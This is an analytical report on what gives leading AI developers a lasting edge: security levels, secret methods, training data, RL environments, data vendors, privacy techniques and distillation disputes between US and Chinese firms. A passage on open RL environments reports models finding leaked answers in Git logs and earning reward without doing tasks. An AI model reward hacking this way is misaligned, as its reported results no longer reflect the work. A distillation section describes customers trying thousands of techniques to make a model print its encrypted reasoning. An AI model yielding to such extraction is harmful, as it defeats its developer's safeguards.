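| 5 | A top-priority operation by a leading state | Up to $1 billion | They cannot work remotely on insights, and may have to live on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the burden of tighter security with a hypothetical researcher, Dr Chen, who selects training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on that data. With ordinary security, she can read the whole recipe in an internal repository. At security level 2, the team working on the recipe gives her a summary. At level 4, two people must approve her request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that can identify her if the copy leaks. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a security officer reviews the summary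 before someone carries it to her on a physical storage device.

Restrictions like these could slow research considerably. For example, researchers who cannot see each other's work may miss methods that work well together. Levels 4 and 5 also take years to prepare and may require government help. The experts largely agreed that strong measures were burdensome and that they were necessary against the most capable attackers, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden.

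If tighter security slowed research by 10%, a company would lose a little over a month of progress each year. That loss would be too much to protect one method that rivals will discover in a month, but reasonable to protect a collection of methods that keeps the company six months ahead.

### Few lasting secrets, or one worth guarding

Buck and Anders think AI companies do not have "that much secret sauce". They point out that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Several supposed secrets were also known to more than one company. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it. A company can overestimate or underestimate how exclusive its methods are. OpenAI seems to have wrongly assumed that competitors already knew how to train reasoning models.

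The small gap between models doesn't prove that all developers have the same methods. Buck and Anders acknowledge that open-weight developers probably trained on the outputs of stronger models, which would hide how far these developers' own methods lag. Mertens and colleagues found that differences between companies accounted for 14–18% of the variation in models' performance. But their equation treats each company's advantage as constant, so it cannot show how long any method stayed exclusive. The effect of a method that stayed secret for six months would be part of the unexplained variation between models.

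Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for much stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that leading companies were developing the breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He expected American companies to be years ahead of China by default, and thought that keeping their methods secret could give them an advantage equal to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He predicted that without better security, the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

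Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would be important and that companies would publish less. The low end of his estimate for the value of secret methods also looks plausible, since Epoch AI has estimated that reasoning training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some tests. But the lead of several years did not appear. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14, according to Epoch AI.

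This does not settle whether he was right about leaks, because he expected a long lead only if companies kept their secrets. Chinese developers could have stolen methods, rediscovered them or learned from the outputs of American models, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. DeepSeek's published work on R1 does show that a capable rival could describe its own working method soon after o1 appeared. If rediscovery is usually this fast, even perfect security would extend a leader's advantage by months rather than years.

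Aschenbrenner's best historical example is from 1940, when Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them, which would help to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner considers this decisive, though historians have questioned how much the error mattered. Either way, the secret was valuable because the rival reached the wrong answer on its own. Similarly, an AI company may gain most from keeping a method secret when it looks unpromising in small experiments.

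He also argues that a secret can be kept even if it is quick to explain. Employees of quantitative trading firms told him they could ruin their firm's advantage in an hour of conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their edge. Unlike AI companies, however, trading firms don't usually launch products that reveal what is possible.

The evidence suggests that most methods stay exclusive for a few months after launch, and that a major one can occasionally stay exclusive for more than a year, counting the months before launch. A leader probably gains little by guarding hundreds of small improvements at RAND's higher security levels. Guarding the early evidence for a new approach makes more sense, since rivals may not yet know the approach is worth trying.

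### When AI does the research

AI that can do AI research could keep methods exclusive for longer by reducing the pressure to launch products. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Half of the 20 who clearly answered expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and 20% expected public release. Others pointed to factors that work against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting.

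Companies already keep some models to themselves for a time. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives the example of an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition months before its planned release. Safety concerns could lengthen such delays. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that staff at both companies were worried about releasing their internal models.

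Keeping an AI model internal also changes how competitors do research. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation races in which those who can see the best current solution can improve it in small steps, while others need a larger leap to surpass a solution they cannot see. The leader has a second advantage if its best AI also does much of its research.

AI could help rivals rediscover methods faster. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to find a method, and AI makes every company's researchers three times as productive. The rival now needs only four months. The leader can do as much research in those four months as it used to do in 12, so the method is exclusive for less time but gives the leader about the same advantage. If only the leader's researchers become faster, the rival still needs 12 months, and in that time the leader does as much research as it used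 to do in three years.

The outcome depends largely on whether rivals can use similarly capable AI. A leader that sells access to its best research model may lose its exclusive methods sooner, even if it publishes none of them. Compute limits the effect, because AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and discovering a method faster doesn't shorten the final training run by much.

### Publishing now, later or not at all

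Suppose a leader launches a product four months after first using a method, and rivals need another six months to reproduce it. The leader gives up ten months of exclusivity by publishing at first use, six by publishing at launch, and none by publishing six months after launch. A short delay can therefore protect most of the leader's advantage and still let other researchers benefit eventually.

The calculation is harder when the leader doesn't know how long rivals will need. If rivals have an 80% chance of needing six months after launch and a 20% chance of needing three years, the average is 12 months. But if six months pass and no rival has the method, the six-month case is ruled out, and the leader can expect another 30 months of exclusivity. An automatic six-month embargo would end just when the leader had learned that the secret was unusually valuable. The leader should therefore check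 whether rivals have caught up before publishing, though OpenAI's mistaken assumption about reasoning models suggests this can be hard to tell.

Publishing immediately makes most sense when rivals already have the method or will have it very soon. MBZUAI released the methods behind K2-Horizon in September 2026, at the same time as the models. Many of the main techniques, such as mixtures of experts, were already in wide use, so the leading companies probably learned little they could not have found elsewhere.

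Google DeepMind's six-month publication embargo is an example of publishing later. Competitors have recently needed about that long to match a new model, so a typical method may have little exclusivity left when the embargo ends. A paper about a method that the company has not yet used in a product could still reveal a great deal.

Character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, is a current example of a method that companies withhold. Buck and Anders wrote in May 2026 that very little was public about how leading companies do it. They think the most important knowledge insiders have is how companies train models to behave safely, so this secrecy may hinder outside safety researchers more than secrecy about a new optimizer would.

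## Datasets and training environments

Rivals can often download data similar to a leader's or pay people to make it, whereas they may have to rediscover a training method. Sharing a dataset would help a rival more if the data is scarce and if training on it improves many abilities. A rival here can be a company or a state, since most of the examples concern American and Chinese developers.

### What each kind of data costs

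Pre-training uses by far the most data. The largest known text collections hold more than 15 trillion tokens, which Dennis and colleagues equate to about 128 million books. Trask and Strahm's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* estimates that the 30 trillion tokens behind Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth take up about 180 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen ordinary hard drives.

Post-training needs much less data, but each item costs far more. Alibaba and ByteDance pay Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) for tasks such as drafting legal advice or assessing a company's profits, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Records of real users at work cost more. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a full record of complex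 work across several programs.

At those prices, 10,000 user records would cost about $1.5 million to $4.4 million. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest recent model, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Data can therefore cost as much as compute at this stage of training.

The last two columns of the table are rough judgements.

| Data | What it adds | Main holders | Cost | Does a frontier rival have it? | Help to a frontier rival |
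|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Language and general knowledge | Anyone, through web archives | Free to download | Yes | Almost none |
| Filtered collections | The same knowledge for less compute | Developers and open projects | Free if open, otherwise many test runs | It has its own | Small to moderate |
| Licensed books, journals and news | Reliable and recent text | Publishers | A negotiated fee, often confidential | It can negotiate its own deals | Small to moderate |
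| Human ratings and expert demonstrations | Helpful answers and professional skills | Developers and data vendors | Often tens of dollars a task or more | Partly | Moderate to large |
| Synthetic data | Worked solutions and rare examples | Developers with strong models | Mostly compute | Partly | Moderate to large |
| User interactions | What people want and where models fail | Companies with popular products | Hundreds of dollars a record | Only from its own users | Moderate |
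| Reinforcement-learning environments | Practice at long tasks | Developers, vendors and open projects | Engineers' and experts' time | Partly | Large if the difficulty suits its model |
| Scientific, medical or language data | Skill in one field or language | Hospitals, laboratories and governments | Varies widely | Often not | Usually small |

Trask and Strahm point out that every buyer of a dataset can become a competing seller. A leader cannot recall copied data, but it can stop supplying new material. Cutting off supply matters most for ratings, user records and environments, because they become less useful as models improve, while a collection of books or medical scans can stay useful for years.

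Synthetic data is a special case because making good examples takes a strong model. Dennis and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which developers with the best data and models can also make the best new data. A leader that shares its synthetic text also passes on some abilities of the model that generated it.

### Open collections

Many open text collections start from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages. The open project LAION offers hundreds of millions of images with matching text. In 2025, Dennis and colleagues thought such collections might not be enough on their own to train an advanced system. The release of K2-Horizon's training data has since made far more data available.

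Small developers can now build on other people's data filtering. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers combined about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them web text, from four public sources. They relied on the sources' existing filters and added only three simple rules of their own. One rule kept only the FineWeb-Edu documents that scored at least 3 for educational quality, about a quarter of that collection.

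An open text collection saved the OPEN-1B team months of work that a frontier developer has already done. Such a collection is therefore likely to help newcomers much more than a leader's closest rival. But any developer with a large cluster can use it too, and may get more out of it than the universities and small companies the publisher wanted to help.

### Filters, mixtures and ordering

Anyone can download Common Crawl, so the valuable part of a web collection is often the method for choosing text from it. The Dwarkesh Podcast found a 12-fold gain from better data. A leader could pass on much of a gain like that by describing its filter, without sharing any text.

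Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filters still help when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the sample, and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, often repeating the same text many times, and measured prediction error on three other collections.

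The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute and the best with the most compute, but only models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on all five filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

Larger collections need far more compute before filtering stops helping. With the 670-million-token sample, the 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the unfiltered text to outperform training on text filtered by a standard method, RefinedWeb. With a 10-billion-token sample, it needed about ten passes. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, compute rises from about 4 × 10^18 operations to 6 × 10^20, or 150 times more compute for 15 times more text.

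Mohri and colleagues project that filtering a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would help a developer until its training run reached about 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pre-training runs, or about 250 times if Mertens and colleagues' higher estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. The projection goes more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which also left out synthetic data and mixture-of-experts models, so the exact figure is very uncertain. For now, though, a leader should assume that a good web filter is useful to developers of every size, including its closest rivals.

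The best mixture of sources is harder to transfer, because it depends on how much of each source a developer has. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines why mixtures that work in small experiments often fail in large runs. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of medical text and wants it to make up 10% of the mixture. A test run on 1 billion tokens would use a tenth of the medical text once, but a full run on 1 trillion tokens would use all of it 100 times. A rival that copied the leader's percentages would have the same problem if its medical collection were much smaller than the leader's.

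A rival may also be able to find a good mixture without testing every candidate. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) tested some mixtures of post-training data and used the results to predict how others would perform. The best mixture was mostly mathematics, with some code to keep training stable. If such predictions also work for larger models, keeping a post-training mixture secret may give a leader little advantage.

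The order of the data can matter as well. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used only 30,509 of about 2.2 million available reinforcement-learning tasks, or 1.4%. Its selection rule favoured tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The rule takes a few lines to write down and is most useful to a developer with far more tasks than it can run.

Published documentation of training data can reveal recipes like these. Dennis and colleagues note that detailed documentation could help other developers learn which kinds of data are most valuable. A leader that wants to be open about copyright or personal data could list its sources and leave out the filter thresholds and mixture percentages.

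### Reinforcement-learning environments

A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of automatically graded tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. In October 2026, Xiaomi released environments with about 7,000 tasks, including 3,000 in software engineering and 2,000 in web development. The rest covered office work and reproducing known security flaws. Xiaomi also released its training software and the 9-billion-parameter model it used to test the environments. The table gives the model's scores on five of the 11 tests.

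| Test | Before training in the environments | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench mini (security flaws) | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| OfficeQA Pro (office documents) | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (use of software tools) | 35.2 | 38.0 |

The score rose on all 11 tests, by 7.5 points on average. Four of the tests, including the one on security flaws, use the same kinds of tasks as the training, so they are weaker evidence of general ability. Before this stage, Xiaomi had trained the small model on text from its larger ones, which raised the average by about 16 points. The experiment shows that a few thousand good tasks can clearly improve a small model, but not how much they would help a frontier developer.

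Other developers began using Xiaomi's tasks almost at once. By November, Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning had used them in training a 120-billion-parameter model. They used ten open collections in all, including *Endless Terminals* (2026), a set of command-line tasks, but built most of their 147 environments themselves.

Nearly all the open environments had defects. Some had incomplete instructions or no reference solution, and others let the model earn a reward without doing the task. Zarov and colleagues report that making them usable took significant work. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of Xiaomi's environments had leaks in their Git logs, the records of past changes to the code, where a model may be able to find the answer.

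A model that trains on such tasks can learn to look for leaked answers instead of solving problems. CMLKevin and Sun worry that this encourages more dangerous behaviour later. A leader that repairs an environment before releasing it will probably make the models that others train there safer, but it will also make the environment more useful to a rival.

How much an environment helps also depends on how often the rival's model succeeds in it. Xiaomi has its model attempt each task 16 times and discards the task for that round if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, since there is then nothing to compare. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the round is useful is:

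**1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16**

Suppose the leader's model succeeds 99.9% of the time. Only 1.6% of rounds are then useful for training it, so the leader may see no harm in giving the environment away. But for a rival whose model succeeds 30% of the time, more than 99% of rounds are useful. An environment that is of little use to the leader can therefore be ideal for a rival one generation behind. A much weaker model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would also learn from only 1.6% of rounds.

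### American data vendors and Chinese developers

Even if a leading developer keeps its own data secret, its suppliers may sell similar data to rivals. The six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The sales include some reinforcement-learning environments, but there is no separate estimate for those.

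Estimates of the market differ widely. Huxiu puts China's whole budget for core high-end data at up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million), less than Forbes's figure for American vendors alone. The two estimates may cover different kinds of data.

观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as vendors with Chinese customers. Mercor, which organises professionals to write and grade training examples, reportedly earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), so its Chinese sales in the second quarter were less than about $12 million. If the Forbes estimate is right, most of the money went to other vendors.

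The share could grow. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (The Information) reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to serve more Chinese developers. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported in July that Mercor had also bought Deeptune, which makes training environments.

*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that the United States restricts chips but ignores data vendors, and that it could use existing law to stop vendors' sales to Chinese developers. Scale AI, a data vendor, already refuses to sell to them. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) gives the company's reasons, including that training data reveals the priorities of the American developers that ordered it. A vendor could reveal these priorities without reselling any customer's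 files, by designing similar tasks for a rival. Scale also benefits commercially if the government restricts its competitors. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that the chief executive of Mercor, another data vendor, has rejected accusations that the company helps Chinese customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

A ban would probably delay Chinese developers more than stop them. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so its customers are mostly buying skilled people's time, and Alibaba and ByteDance already recruit their own experts. The Chinese government has also called for experts to do more of this work. But Huxiu describes serious quality problems among Chinese suppliers. In one case, subcontractors kept passing on a 5-million-yuan order until the price had fallen to between 1.5 and 3 yuan an item, and only the first 5% of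 the work was done carefully.

Chinese buyers test a supplier's data by training models with and without it, and they permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help. Reliable data from American vendors may therefore save these buyers time now, but this advantage could shrink as Chinese suppliers improve.

Vendors can also leak data by accident. In March 2026, attackers compromised Mercor through its software supply chain, and Meta paused its work with the company. A leading developer with tight security of its own may still have copies of its most expensive data at a much less secure supplier.

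### Local-language and scientific data

Sharing data for a neglected language looks like one of the safest ways to help other countries. Dennis and colleagues note that most leading models work best for English speakers. Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere, collected open training data in dozens of underrepresented languages.

A collection like this is small by frontier standards. Adding 1 billion tokens in one language to a 30-trillion-token collection would enlarge it by only about 0.003%. A frontier rival's model would probably answer better in that language but gain little in programming or mathematics. This argument is plausible, but it rests on proportions rather than a measured result.

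The case for sharing language data is weakest when the language is the rival's own. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content and that China plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. A large collection of good Chinese text could help Chinese developers in their home market even if it didn't make their models better at mathematics. When the rival is a company, data in any language can help it win customers who speak that language.

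Some data also has wider uses than its subject suggests. A set of mathematics problems covers one subject, but NebulaExp-8B's developers wanted mathematics to make up most of their post-training mixture. Problems whose answers a program can check are especially useful in reinforcement learning, and the reasoning a model practises on them may help with other tasks.

Narrow data can be exactly what the leading developers in a scientific field need. AlphaFold 2 and its academic competitor RoseTTAFold both learned from public archives of protein structures. If a leader in that field released a large private collection of structures, it would directly help its closest rivals, even though general-purpose language models might not improve at all. Some biological data could also help people make pathogens.

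A leader can check how narrow a dataset is by training two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without. If scores improve only in the intended language or field, sharing the data is unlikely to help a general-purpose rival much. As with a training method, the leader should run the test at the rival's level, and should include reinforcement learning if the data could be turned into tasks with checkable answers.

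### Letting others use data without giving them a copy

A holder of sensitive data can let others train on it under agreed terms. In the public data trusts that Dennis and colleagues describe, an organisation licenses data to AI developers and receives a percentage of the revenue from the resulting systems. The money can pay the people who provided the data, but the trust has to detect and punish licensees that break the terms.

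In a secure research environment, approved users work with the data on the holder's computers, and staff check what the users take away. This is a familiar way to study medical records. The checks work well for small results such as tables, which staff can read. But a trained model has billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them which records the model has memorised.

Developers can combine several techniques for privacy-preserving training. In federated learning, each data holder trains the model on its own computers and sends back only changes to the weights. Hardware enclaves keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting it.

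Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. In its basic form, it adds random noise during training so that, for every possible result:

**probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it**

The same limit applies in the other direction. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε at 0.1, including one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. With ε at 1, it can multiply that probability by up to about 2.7. A smaller ε also requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

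| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Unlicensed use, if the trust can detect it | A licensee may keep or leak its copy |
| Secure research environment | Users taking the original records | A trained model may carry out memorised text |
| Federated learning | Collecting all the data in one place | The changes to the weights can reveal some of the data |
| Enclaves and encryption | Others reading the data during training | The finished model may still reveal it |
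| Differential privacy | Learning much about any one person | The model still learns general patterns |

None of these methods by itself settles whether the holder had the right to share the data. A hospital may hold records that its patients never agreed to have used for AI, and a web archive holds pages that other people wrote. A trust can solve this problem if it has permission from the rights holders. Encryption does not solve it, and a model trained on encrypted books may still reproduce passages from them.

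These methods also do little to protect a leader's advantage. Differential privacy hides individual records but lets the model learn the patterns they share, which are what a rival wants from the data. A rival that trains in a secure environment and leaves with the model gets most of the data's benefit, even if it never sees a record. The leader can at least choose who enters, limit how much they train and refuse them access later.

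Trask and Strahm propose "attribution-based control", which would give data owners more control after training. The part of a model that learned from each owner's data would stay separate, and the owner could decide which answers it contributes to. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a hospital could own one section, run it on its own computers and withdraw it later. They argue that the necessary components already exist, though they acknowledge that developers still have to combine them into a working system. They also argue that the components add little more overhead than secure web browsing does, which is hard to accept for homomorphic encryption because it is usually far slower than ordinary computation.

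## Model outputs and open weights as a rival's starting point

A company that sells access to a model also sells potential training data, because a customer can save a few million of the model's answers and train another model on them. These answers are much like the synthetic data that developers generate with their own best models, except that someone else paid to build the model that produced them. Most of the rivals in this section are Chinese companies learning from American ones, though both governments treat this as competition between states.

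### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a "teacher" model answers many prompts and a "student" model trains to predict those answers token by token, as it would any other text. The original technique, from 2015, gave the student more information by training it to match the probability that the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough information to do this. Distillation from a commercial model is therefore training on synthetic data.

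A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers, write new tasks or clean up existing documents. Lambert considers most distillation fairly harmless work of this kind, in which a developer generates many tokens to get a few good ones. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies and the Chinese government both call the method normal, and the dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission.

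A developer with access to a teacher model still needs other inputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, points out that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the developer can collect and how much compute it has for training.

### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

When a student trains on a teacher's written reasoning, it trains on the intermediate steps, including errors and corrections, as well as the final answer. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, the answer alone provides a token or two to learn from, while the reasoning may provide thousands.

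A student can also apply what it learns from reasoning to other subjects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the maker of the Claude models, describes research in which distillation helped a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even though the exchanges contained little about those subjects. A leader worried about the spread of dangerous capabilities therefore can't rely on blocking dangerous questions.

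According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic also found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The second student failed about 44% more tasks, so summaries reduce what a rival can learn. But 71.8% is still a good score, and without the student's score before training, it is hard to say how much the summaries taught it.

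Many companies now show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. Google's Gemini models used to display their reasoning, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped this for fear of distillation. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning. The customer receives it as unreadable text and sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

Encryption hasn't fully solved the problem, because the model can read the block and customers can try to make it print the contents. Anthropic reports that one developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the developer then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

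### How much compute distillation saves

In the clearest public example, DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports. AIME is a competition mathematics exam, MATH is a larger set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
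|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little of its ability on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A leader that tested only MATH would wrongly conclude that a tiny model can copy nearly all of the teacher's ability.

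The estimated compute saving varies just as much. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. R1 was also an unusually good teacher model because DeepSeek lets anyone read its full reasoning. A developer that saw only summaries of that reasoning would probably have saved less.

Epoch AI found two rough comparisons that cover a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do worse on tests that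 require a lot of factual knowledge.

From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a rival with 10% of the leader's compute could train as if it had 40%. The rival would gain a lot for the price of a subscription but would still be behind.

A distilled model's test scores can also overstate how well it does on other tasks, because its developer may have collected answers to questions like those on well-known tests. Training on the outputs of some models can also make the new model worse. Lambert says researchers have seen this many times and that getting another model's outputs to help is a research problem in itself.

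Reinforcement learning further limits the benefit of distillation. The student model has to learn from its own attempts at a task, which a teacher's text can't replace, and producing those attempts takes most of the compute at this stage. A developer that distils a leading model therefore still needs its own training environments, engineers and chips to get the best results.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

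In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its response. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to collect nearly 29 million more, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's September report covered seven developers.

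| Developer | Exchanges in earlier accusations | Exchanges in the September report | What Anthropic says the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 151 million, May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Secretly answered some customers with Claude and saved the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | Did the same with some users of coding tools |
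| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Resold access to American models through a shell company |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million in 17 days | Extracted reasoning and used Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | None | No count | Bought other people's exchanges with Claude |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers mostly went through resellers that create accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. It attributes the campaigns to particular companies based on network addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

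Other American organisations have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had bypassed its access limits and collected outputs for training, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies go further than Anthropic, calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and saying that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

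The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5, in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't describe how DeepSeek made the original R1.

### China's reply and researchers' doubts

China's commerce ministry said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of double standards and of turning a normal industry technique into a political weapon, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. The foreign ministry called the accusations a smear.

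The ministries' general denials don't address the accounts and payment records that Anthropic describes. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the state-run Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime and called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

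No outsider has checked Anthropic's counts. The American think tank SCSP wants stronger protection against distillation, but its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, still describes the earlier figures as the provider's allegations. Independent confirmation would be valuable because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter chip controls.

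Even if the counts are right, they don't show how much the student models improved. Lambert wrote after the February accusation that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens an exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. But he didn't think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training abilities overall.

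The September figures weaken the first part of that argument. Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in its February accusation. Not all of these were training data, since some served DeepSeek's customers, but the number is no longer obviously too small to matter. Lambert's point about reinforcement learning still holds because it doesn't depend on the number of exchanges.

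The history of the gap between American and Chinese models is another reason for doubt. SCSP estimates that the gap on an index of many benchmarks shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, and Anthropic's largest counts are from 2026, so most of the narrowing came before any distillation documented in detail. Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and SCSP warns that benchmark data can't separate their own engineering from what they copied.

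Distillation has probably helped several Chinese developers, especially with coding and agent tasks. The public evidence is too weak to support the agencies' view that these companies' progress depends mainly on distillation.

### The American bill and sanctions

The main American proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which would use export controls and sanctions to punish foreign companies for unauthorised distillation. In late July, Yam News reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026) that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill without objection. This conflicts with a Huxiu report from earlier that month that the whole House had passed it. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

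Critics cited by Yam News say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service to define illegal distillation. Terms of service are private contracts, and a company can rewrite them whenever it likes. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would protect safety research and open-source work. They also object to a planned public list of offenders, because the government might take AI companies' word for who belongs on it.

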